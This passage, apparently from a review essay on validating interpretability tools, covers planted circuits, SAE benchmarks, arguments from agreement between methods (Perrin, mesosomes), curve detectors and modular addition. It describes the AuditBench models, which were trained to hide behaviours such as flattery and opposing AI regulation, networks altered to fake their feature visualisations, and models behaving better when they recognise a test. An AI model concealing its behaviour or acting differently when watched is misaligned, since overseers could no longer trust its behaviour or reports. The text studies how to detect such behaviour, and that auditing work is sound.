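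They then searched the whole adapter for a circuit. A set of latents counted as one only if removing it stopped the response on every test prompt, and keeping it without the rest of the adapter preserved the response almost as often as the full adapter did. The table shows how much of the circuit they found lay in the planted area:

| Planted latents per matrix | Share expected by chance | Share of the circuit in the planted area |
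|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 42% |
| None (same area as for 8) | 12.5% | 11% |

These are medians of two or three runs, and single runs varied widely, from 57% to 100% in the top row. The bottom row is a control in which the trigger examples could change any latent. It shows that the search does not favour the first latents in each group.

The search found the right area but not a unique circuit. In all 11 models with a planted circuit, some set of latents drawn entirely from the planted area met both conditions. But with one or two planted latents per matrix, most of the latents in the circuit the search returned came from outside that area. The planted area also contained latents that suppressed the response when the rest of the adapter was missing, so keeping the whole area reproduced the response in only two of the 11 models. Méloux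 and colleagues found many valid circuits in tiny networks, and this result suggests the same ambiguity exists in a model with two billion parameters. The search also had to be given the trigger, which an auditor usually wouldn't know in advance.

### Models with a hidden behaviour

An auditor usually wants to know what a model does that its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test cases, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Another is giving enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The models were also trained not to disclose their behaviours.

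An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to over 50% by using a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation.

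Interpretability tools had mixed results. The best were activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For one training method, they beat the ordinary agent on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours and raised its success on opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs helped less often. In one successful case, the latents most active on 50 general prompts had labels such as "AI governance and oversight", which led the agent to ask the right questions.

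Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. With some tools, the agent often failed even when the output was sufficient. It used good tools only a few times, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and didn't recognise it as the hidden one. Calibrating a tool therefore has to include whoever reads its output.

These audits measure whether a tool is useful, not whether its descriptions are accurate. A latent labelled "AI governance and oversight" could be a mixture of several features and still help an auditor find the right subject.

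### When a positive control fails

A researcher with a new model and a new question may have no benchmark, but can still include a positive control, a case where the structure is known to be present. The Greenwich schoolboys' disc with real lines was one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in which a positive control prevented a false conclusion about OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model.

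Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies in the part of activation space that represents moral content. The test described that part with three directions and measured the fraction of another direction's length that lay within it. It used activations at the last marker before the model's reply, where the model decides whether to refuse. A low fraction for the refusal direction would seem to show that it has little to do with morality.

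The positive control was a set of known moral directions, each left out in turn and then measured against the moral part of the space. They should have scored high but scored only 0.40–0.47. The random baseline was 0.557, which only 5% of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations exceeded. The measurement therefore did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, so a low score for the refusal direction could not show that moral content was absent.

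The cause was that activations at that marker vary in very few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. Four components with equal variance give 16/4, or 4, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4. At the marker in OLMo the ratio was 14.7. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length within any three of them. That is inside the range of the positive control. With 4,000 equally used dimensions, the figure would be about 0.03, and a reading of 0.40 would stand out clearly.

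Reblitz-Richardson's first rule is therefore to place every reading on a scale that includes a random baseline and a positive control, and not to report absence where the control falls below the baseline. Three more rules come from other failures in the same research programme:

- If an intervention gives erratic results, check a different outcome that it should also affect. Swapping content between prompts changed Llama-3.1-8B's refusals erratically but its moral judgements consistently. The swap worked, but the model was already refusing 83–100% of the time, which left little room for change.
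- Calculate the smallest effect that an experiment could detect before running it, and state that limit alongside any finding of no effect.
- Report where an intervention takes place relative to the layer where the model settles on its answer. A difference of 1.03 between Llama and OLMo at layer 16 fell to 0.26 at layer 12, because Llama had already made its decision by layer 16.

For the original question, Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing the directions for refusal and moral judgement directly. Their cosine similarity in OLMo was at most 0.10, which shows no detectable connection. This is weak evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model actively separates the two, because roughly a third of random pairs in so few dimensions would be as close to perpendicular.

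The rules also come from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. A low participation ratio can give a false alarm. In GPT-OSS-20B the ratio was low, but the positive control read 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the control as the deciding test.

### Are known systems too unlike real ones?

The main objection to all these calibrations is that a tool might fail on an artificial system and work on a natural one, or the reverse. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, but reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. If a method can't explain the chip, they see little reason to trust it on a brain.

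This reply works only if the known system is easier in the ways that matter to the tool, and the artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues may not be. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, an inactive feature's direction typically picks up interference of about √20/10, or 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then register at full strength or more, twice the number of active features. TopK's near-perfect recovery shows that the directions can be learned despite this interference, but a real network may have less of it.

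SynthSAEBench is closer to what researchers expect of a language model. It spreads its features over 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The same calculation gives interference of about 0.21, so almost no inactive feature looks fully active. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees in which a specific feature, such as a breed of dog, can be active only when the general feature, dog, is active. Some features are active more often than others, and the activation vectors have about the same norm as those in a layer of Pythia.

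SAEs trained on this benchmark behave in several ways like those trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs match the true features best although they reconstruct relatively poorly, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. Probes also detect features better than SAEs do, scoring 0.974 against about 0.88 for the best SAE on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs' failures on language models can't all be due to concepts that aren't directions, because SAEs also fall short on this benchmark, where every feature is a direction by construction.

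That argument is sound for faults that appear in both settings, but artificial data that resembles a real model in a few known patterns may not resemble it in others. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" they have not thought to include. The results can also depend on how the artificial data is constructed. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the data. This is still a reason to avoid SCR, since nobody can tell which variant a real model resembles.

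Planting a circuit in Gemma is another way to address the objection, because everything except the adapter is a naturally trained model. The adapter is unusual, though, because it keeps only eight latents active per matrix. The researchers found much smaller circuits in it than in an ordinary adapter.

In AuditBench, models that learned a planted behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. A tool's success rate on one group would poorly predict its success rate on the other, and a behaviour that arose by accident during ordinary training might not resemble either kind of planted behaviour.

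## When does agreement between methods show that something is real?

When a structure arose in ordinary training rather than being planted by researchers, they have no known answer to check a tool against and can only compare tools with one another. If they find the same structure with a probe, an SAE and a patching experiment, the agreement is evidence that the structure is real, because three different methods would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The strength of this argument from coincidence depends on how different the methods' mistakes would be.

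Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, discusses an example from Ian Hacking. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope shows the same bodies in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for two unrelated physical processes to produce matching artifacts. But the samples were the same for both microscopes so, as Nederbragt points out, the bodies could still have formed when the blood was collected, stored or prepared. The agreement also doesn't show what the bodies are, a question Hacking left to biochemistry.

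### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The best-known argument from coincidence concerns molecules, whose existence some scientists still doubted in 1900. Avogadro's number, *N*, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. If molecules did not exist, we would have no reason to expect different ways of calculating *N* to agree.

In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (Perrin, 1926), Jean Perrin recalled that the theory of gases had produced estimates of Avogadro's number between 40 and 120 × 10²². Physicists had used a gas's viscosity to work out how far a molecule travels between collisions, and from that its size. Perrin admired this reasoning but thought it could not convince anyone by itself, because it relied on doubtful assumptions, for example that molecules are spheres. He thought the values would be convincing if "entirely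 different paths" led to the same ones.

One of Perrin's own paths used tiny grains suspended in water. Air is thinner at the top of a mountain because gravity pulls molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin found that equal-sized grains thin out with height in the same way, over a fraction of a millimetre. If there are $n_0$ grains at one level and $n$ at a height $h$ above it, then

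$$N = \frac{RT}{w\,h}\,\ln\frac{n_0}{n}$$

where $w$ is the weight of a grain after allowing for buoyancy, $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is the gas constant. Perrin could measure everything on the right-hand side. He also calculated *N* from how far the grains wandered and from how much they rotated. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1926), his three methods gave 68.2, 68.8 and 65 × 10²².

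Other physicists reached similar values without using grains. They counted the helium atoms that a gram of radium emits, about 34 billion a second, and collected the gas, about 39 cubic millimetres a year. A mole of helium fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

Perrin eventually compared thirteen procedures for measuring Avogadro's number, which gave values from 60 to 75 × 10²². If thirteen numbers fell at random between 40 and 120, the chance that all of them would lie within 15 of one another would be about one in 50 million. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, names this close agreement as one source of the argument's strength. Other sources were that the procedures relied on independent theories, that some were very reliable, and that Perrin could explain the discordant results. The agreement was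 better evidence that molecules exist than that Perrin had the right number, because his own three values were 8–14% higher than the modern one, 60.2 × 10²².

Philosophers dispute how Perrin's argument worked. According to Coko, Robert Hudson thinks Perrin trusted the height method and used it to calibrate the others. Bas van Fraassen thinks Perrin grounded the theory's central number in measurement but did not establish that molecules exist.

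### Robustness

The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a general account of arguments from agreement between methods in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). He calls a result robust if scientists reach it in several independent ways. To test for robustness, they compare independent methods, identify what stays the same across them, find the conditions on which the agreement depends, and explain any disagreements.

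Wimsatt compares a chain of reasoning with a set of separate routes to one conclusion. If each of $m$ steps or routes fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{whole chain holds}) = (1-p)^m, \qquad P(\text{every route fails}) = p^m$$

A chain of five steps, each with a 10% chance of error, holds only 59% of the time. Five independent routes to the same conclusion, each with a 30% chance of error, all fail only 0.24% of the time.

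The second formula is wrong if the routes share a mistake. Wimsatt's example is group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models, built by different biologists, nearly all implied that group selection rarely matters. Michael Wade then experimented with flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection among individuals over a wide range of conditions. When Wade re-examined the models, he found five common assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all of them.

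Twelve SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty could all mislead researchers in the same way, because that penalty favours absorption in every run. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) argues that one well-known defence of agreement among models requires a kind of independence that models can't have.

Requiring agreement can also remove something real. Engineers combine many spacecraft pictures of Mars to average out random noise and make the planet's features clearer. This also removed Deimos, one of Mars's moons, because it was in a different place in each picture. The scientists knew that Deimos existed, so they could adjust the program to recover it. When a latent appears in one SAE but not in eight others, researchers don't already know whether it is real.

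### How much a second report adds

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a network contains a certain structure. Two methods are available, each of which detects the structure 90% of the time if it is present and reports it 30% of the time if it is absent. One positive report raises the researcher's belief to 43%. If the methods are independent, two positive reports raise it to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^2}{0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.162}{0.234} \approx 69\%$$

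Now suppose a shared flaw makes both methods report an absent structure 20% of the time. Each method still has a false-report rate of 30%, so in the cases without the flaw it must err independently 12.5% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that both report an absent structure rises from 0.09 to

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^2 = 0.2125$$

Two positive reports then raise belief only to 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.8 × 0.2125), or 49%. Adding more methods with the same flaw doesn't help:

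| Positive reports | Belief if errors are independent | Belief if methods share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 87% | 47% |
| 4 | 95% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, reports after the second lower belief slightly. If the structure is absent and two methods have reported it, the flaw almost certainly caused both reports, and a third method with that flaw will also report the structure about 95% of the time. If the structure is present, the third method will report it 90% of the time.

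A third method without the flaw would be much more informative. With the same 90% and 30% rates, a positive result from it would raise belief from 49% to 74%, and a negative result would lower it to 12%.

Researchers therefore need to know how different methods must be for their agreement to count as good evidence. Claveau and Grenier discuss the common view that, other things being equal, diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that using different materials, assumptions or theories isn't enough to justify an argument from robustness. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that any of the usual probabilistic definitions describes the right kind of difference, and favours one based on elimination. On his account, a new method is valuable if it can rule out another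 explanation of the earlier results. A researcher who suspects a particular flaw in the earlier methods would then choose one without that flaw, even if it resembles them in other respects.

### What settled the mesosome dispute?

Philosophers also disagree about this in the case of the mesosome, a supposed bacterial organelle that turned out to be an artifact of chemical fixation. In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen used the case to test robustness and concluded that robustness had failed. He argued that electron microscopists had not used robustness to decide whether mesosomes were real, and would not have been justified in doing so. According to Nederbragt, Rasmussen instead thought the outcome depended on shifting methods and standards and on negotiation within research groups. Rasmussen also thought the lack of support from biochemistry helped lead biologists to reject the mesosome.

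Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* that a fuller reading of the research vindicates robustness, because the more robust body of evidence counted against mesosomes. The preparations that showed mesosomes relied on chemical fixatives and so shared much of their theory, whereas the evidence against mesosomes came from methods with less in common.

Hudson rejects this account and argues that microscopists used "reliable process reasoning" instead. In his account, they examined what was known about each procedure, concluded that freezing was more likely to preserve the cell as it was, and so trusted the results from frozen specimens. Nederbragt objects that microscopists would have had no reason to re-examine their procedures until something cast doubt on mesosomes. On this view, the conflict with freeze-fracture results prompted the reassessment.

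The probability example suggests that each of them is partly right. As Rasmussen's argument implies, someone in the 1960s who only counted the preparations that showed mesosomes would have believed in them. Culp is right that this count was misleading because the preparations could share a flaw. But recognising the flaw required knowing what fixatives do to a cell, which is the kind of knowledge Hudson emphasises. Robustness therefore can't replace an understanding of the instruments.

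Nederbragt also distinguishes comparing two ways of preparing a specimen from comparing microscopy with biochemistry. Comparing chemical fixation with freezing can show whether a structure appears without fixatives, but both specimens are still viewed under an electron microscope. Biochemistry does not rely on microscopy and can also show what a structure does. Two SAE designs that find the same latent are more like the two preparation methods, so their agreement is weak evidence about the latent's function.

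### The experimenter's regress

Judging which procedures are reliable runs into what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. A good instrument gives the right result, but at the frontier of research, scientists don't know the right result until they have a good instrument. Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, and other physicists built detectors that found nothing. To judge whether those detectors worked, physicists seemed to need to know whether there were waves to detect, which was the question the detectors were meant to answer. Collins argued that experiments alone could not end such a dispute.

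Nederbragt describes an everyday example from a laboratory that studies whether bacteria invade cultured cells. If a new student finds no invasion, his supervisors assume that he made a mistake and disregard his results until he can reliably produce it. This is reasonable when the effect is well established. If the effect were an artifact, though, the same policy would lead them to dismiss evidence against it, much as Wood's hosts at Blondlot's laboratory dismissed his failure to see N-rays by telling him that his eyes were not sensitive enough.

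The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied to Collins that calibration can break the circle. Physicists could feed pulses of known energy into a detector and see whether it registered them, whatever they believed about gravitational waves. The invasion experiments include a similar check, using a strain of *Salmonella* known to invade cells and a strain of *E. coli* known not to. Calibration is informative only to the extent that the known signal resembles the unknown one. Likewise, the main worry about testing interpretability tools on planted circuits is that these may not resemble the circuits models learn in ordinary training.

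Two methods can also calibrate each other. Nederbragt repeats Culp's account of how Sutcliffe and Gilbert worked out the DNA sequence of a gene that codes for the protein penicillinase. A colleague, Knowles, knew the protein's amino acid sequence. When the three compared results, they first checked the DNA sequence against the protein sequence, then used the DNA to put pieces of the protein in order and correct a few errors.

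The match between the two amino acid sequences was detailed enough to be strong evidence even if both contained errors. If all 20 amino acids were equally likely, two unrelated sequences would agree at ten positions in a row about once in ten trillion tries. When interpretability tools agree only that a network "represents deception", their agreement is much weaker evidence, because it could easily arise by chance or from a shared bias.

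### Measures of different things should disagree

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that different methods of measuring the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity). They also required measures of different things to give different results (discriminant validity). Two "deception detectors" that respond only to the length of a text would agree with each other. But they would also agree with a "politeness detector" that responds only to length, which would show that they aren't measuring deception.

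Campbell and Fiske tested for both by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing every pair of measures. Suppose a researcher used a probe and an SAE latent for each of two concepts and found these correlations:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deception probe and deception latent | 0.6 |
| Deception probe and fiction probe | 0.8 |
| Deception latent and fiction latent | 0.8 |

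The 0.6 agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because measures of different concepts agree even more closely when they use the same method. Either the method affects the results more than the concept does, or the examples of deception were mostly fiction.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 language models. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ resembled their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on other bias tests.

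The scoring method affected agreement too. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if both or neither used a language model as a judge, with a regression coefficient of 0.53. The coefficient for measuring the same concept was −0.06. When the researchers distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, sharing a concept did make the rankings more similar, but only half as much as sharing a format (0.14 against 0.28).

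These tests measure model behaviour, not interpretability tools, and benchmarks with a language-model judge may be alike in other ways. But many interpretability studies use such judges, so the result is a reason to check whether agreement holds with a different judge.

### What interpretability tools have in common

Probes, SAEs, patching and verbalisers look very different, but they overlap in several ways:

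| Tool | Use of activations | Data | Assumes that concepts are directions? | Use of language models as judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads them | Labelled examples | Usually | Sometimes, to label examples |
| SAE | Reads them | A large collection of text | Yes | To write and score descriptions |
| Patching | Replaces them and measures the output | Pairs of prompts | Only when patching a direction | Seldom, unless the output is free text |
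| Verbaliser | Reads them and writes text | Text, sometimes with descriptions by another model | Not for its descriptions | To check whether claims are true |

Because all of these tools start from the same activations, they can agree about something the network merely passes along from its input. Running the probe and the SAE on a random network would expose this. Patching also tests whether later layers respond to the information, though they sometimes respond by a route the network doesn't normally use.

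Shared data can make even patching agree with the other tools for the wrong reason. Suppose all the deceptive statements in a dataset come from stories and all the honest ones come from news reports. A probe could learn to detect stories, and the latent that best separates the two groups could be one that responds to stories. Patching from a deceptive prompt to an honest one would also transfer whatever distinguishes a story from a news report. The researcher would need honest stories and deceptive news reports to find out which concept the tools have detected.

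Two methods can also agree misleadingly because both assume that concepts are directions. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius one. Along the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday, both weekend days measure 0.90, Friday and Monday measure 0.22, and the other days are negative. A linear probe for "weekend" and an SAE latent could both find this direction. Their agreement would not show that the network has a separate weekend feature, since any two neighbouring days on the circle would give the same result. A method that allows for curved shapes, or an intervention that rotates the circle, could distinguish a separate weekend feature from a circle of days.

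If the same language model labels a probe's examples, describes an SAE's latents and judges a verbaliser's claims, the three methods could agree because they share that model's bias about what counts as deception. Researchers could use a different model for each task, or have people judge a sample of the descriptions without knowing which tool produced each one.

Researchers can also create agreement by choosing what to compare. If they search a dictionary for the latent closest to a probe's direction, they will find some similarity by chance. To estimate how much, they can randomly rotate the whole dictionary and find the best match again, a baseline that Lim and colleagues used for pairs of SAEs.

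A more demanding test would check for detailed numerical agreement, like Perrin's. Researchers could measure how strongly a deception latent responds to each of 100 new prompts. Before patching anything, they could use those values to predict how much a patch along the probe's direction will change the model's answer to each prompt. They could also try to predict the same effects from a fiction latent. If the deception latent predicted the effects well and the fiction latent did not, the agreement would be unlikely to come from a shared label or from confusing deception with fiction.

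## Which findings about networks rest on independent methods?

Researchers have tested some claims about the inside of neural networks in several quite different ways, though none has as many separate lines of evidence as the value of Avogadro's number. One of the best-documented claims is that image classifiers contain neurons that detect curves.

### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers gave seven arguments, each of which could mislead in its own way:

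| Evidence | Finding | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (adjusting an image until it excites the neuron as much as possible) | The images show curves | Extreme images may not be typical |
| Photographs that activate the neuron | The strongest show curves at the expected angle | Curves may coincide with something else |
| Drawn curves | The neuron responds near its own angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | The researchers choose which shapes to draw |
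| Rotated photographs | As one neuron stops responding, the next one starts | Something that turns with the curve may be the cause |
| Weights leading into the neuron | Line detectors and simpler curve detectors excite it, in a curved arrangement | The reading depends on labels for earlier neurons and ignores many small weights |
| Weights leading out | Detectors for circles and spirals use it | The reading depends on labels for later neurons |
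| A copy with weights set by hand | The copy responds much like the original | A different algorithm might do so too |

The first four share a weakness, because they all rely on the neuron's activations and on a person's judgement of what counts as a curve. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem in one neuron. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those photographs might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the neuron's activations. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves, but the weakly activating ones were mixed. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of its total activation.

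The researchers attribute much of the remainder to curves too subtle for Cammarata to notice. They found these by visualising which earlier neurons had caused the activation. This is weaker evidence than the blind labelling, because many of those earlier neurons also detect lines and curves, so the visualisation might show a curve where the photograph has none.

Feature visualisation is also easier to manipulate than it seemed in 2020. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes altered networks whose visualisations show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, even though the networks respond normally to photographs. The alteration adds a circuit that distinguishes photographs from visualisations. A researcher who traced the weights would have a good chance of finding this circuit, so reading the weights compensates for a weakness in visualisation.

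In the most unusual of the seven tests, reported in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Olah and others used their account of how InceptionV1's curve detectors work to set the weights of a new network by hand. Its neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations, though the network, which had about 50,000 weights, handled colours and textures less well. A badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The evidence that InceptionV1 works the same way comes from its own weights, which have the arrangement the account describes.

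Mostly the same people ran all seven tests, but others have since found curve detectors with different tools. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network. Some latents matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that no known neuron covered. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features for curves at different angles in the second layer of a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from InceptionV1's.

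The number of detectors is less certain. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used an SAE variant that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. One group of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its activations formed a closed loop. Fel and colleagues call the existence of multiple SAE latents "an artifact of the featurizer", meaning that an SAE cuts one continuous loop into pieces.

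Their own tool is biased towards the opposite answer because it is designed to keep such a loop together. The neurons, unlike the latents, are separate parts of the network, which applies a ReLU to each one. Fel and colleagues also found that three wave patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of the group's variance. Smooth variation alone produces such waves, as it does in PCA, so this figure is weak evidence that the network uses the three patterns separately. However, the second pattern would explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated 180 degrees.

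There is therefore good evidence that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves, but the number of units it appears to use depends on the tool. The neurons usually detect curves but are not guaranteed to. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They concluded that the model represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. On an ordinary clock, seven is at 210 degrees and eight at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, the same direction as 90 degrees, or three o'clock.

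The network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit, which according to this account is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Each cosine is largest at the right answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the number after the right answer would score 99.8% as high, but cosines of several frequencies peak together only at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

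The evidence came from several places:

- **Embeddings:** only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much strength, and later parts of the network used five of those.
- **Weights:** ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the final weight matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.
- **Outputs:** the formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores.
- **Removal:** without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Without the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

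The first three share an assumption because they all describe the network in terms of waves. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves means little, but needing so few of them is informative. The removal test also uses waves, but it measures accuracy, and describing a network in terms of waves can't by itself make five frequencies essential and the rest dispensable.

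None of this evidence establishes how the network combines the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks seemed to use a different method. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza, because it uses the inside of the circle. The Pizza averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result. The average is

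$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for the two inputs. For seven and eight on an ordinary clock, the average points to 225 degrees, and doubling gives 450 degrees, or three o'clock again. For one and seven, which are opposite each other, the average is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A Pizza network should therefore give weaker scores when its inputs are far apart on the circle, whereas a Clock network should not. Both methods are periodic and both would fail without their main frequencies, so neither test could tell them apart.

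Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input and confirmed that the feed-forward layer performs the doubling step, but their test doesn't show how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question.

The difference between the Clock and Pizza methods now looks smaller. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. In each, they ran PCA on the numbers entering a group of neurons with the same frequency. Two components captured more than 99% of the variance, and both networks produced the filled disc expected of a Pizza. Both networks' activations were also strongest when the two inputs were close together. After comparing hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory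 but doesn't arise in practice.

Nanda's 95% seems to conflict with this conclusion. If scores followed the pure Pizza formula, their strength would vary as $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, and the best-fitting Clock formula would explain only $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, of their variance. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a ring at the output instead of a disc, so scores weaken for distant inputs but don't vanish. A network could therefore begin like a Pizza and be closer to a Clock at its output. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies used different training settings and clock sizes.

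McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both kinds of network carry out the same, more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is the only hour that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The two papers share several authors and a formula for a neuron's input, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

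The circles themselves have much broader support. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found them. Researchers have found that these networks place numbers on circles whichever method they used, but their results have not always supported the original account of how the networks combine those numbers.

### Group operations

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as addition on a clock or the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation account to other groups. They proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Chan and Nanda had also worked on the modular addition study, which heavily inspired parts of the analysis, so errors in that study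 could carry over.

Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the networks instead use cosets, which divide a group into equal parts. For instance, shuffles can be divided into those that take an even number of swaps and those that take an odd number. A network can compute whether the combination of two shuffles is even or odd from whether each shuffle is even or odd. Several such divisions together can identify the answer.

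The two accounts can fit the same observation. Suppose a neuron has the value +1 for even shuffles and −1 for odd ones. On the first account, these values are one-by-one matrices, and multiplying the values for two shuffles gives the value for the combined shuffle. On the second, they mark which coset a shuffle belongs to. Recording more activations from this neuron would not show which account is right, so a researcher has to look at how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

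Wilson Wu and colleagues later reconciled the two accounts in a fuller one. To measure how much each account explained, they turned it into a formal proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Suppose the explained part of the scores puts the right answer 10 points ahead of every other answer. If the unexplained part can change any score by at most 4 points, the right answer stays at least 2 points ahead, and the proof succeeds for that input. If it can change scores by 6 points, the right answer could fall 2 points behind. The proof then fails for that input even if the network gets it right, because the proof must allow for the largest change the unexplained part could make.

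Checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a bound is evidence of understanding only if it takes less computation than checking every pair.

This method shares few errors with matching neurons to algorithms. It doesn't depend on a plausible label or a sample of inputs, and a gap in the explanation lowers the bound instead of going unnoticed. But a good bound doesn't rule out other explanations, since two different descriptions could both support a proof. The method also requires a precise definition of the right answer, which exists for shuffling cards but not for most of what a language model writes.

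### Evaluation awareness in Claude

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can look for this evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with readings from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English. The results may differ for the newer models Anthropic has since released.

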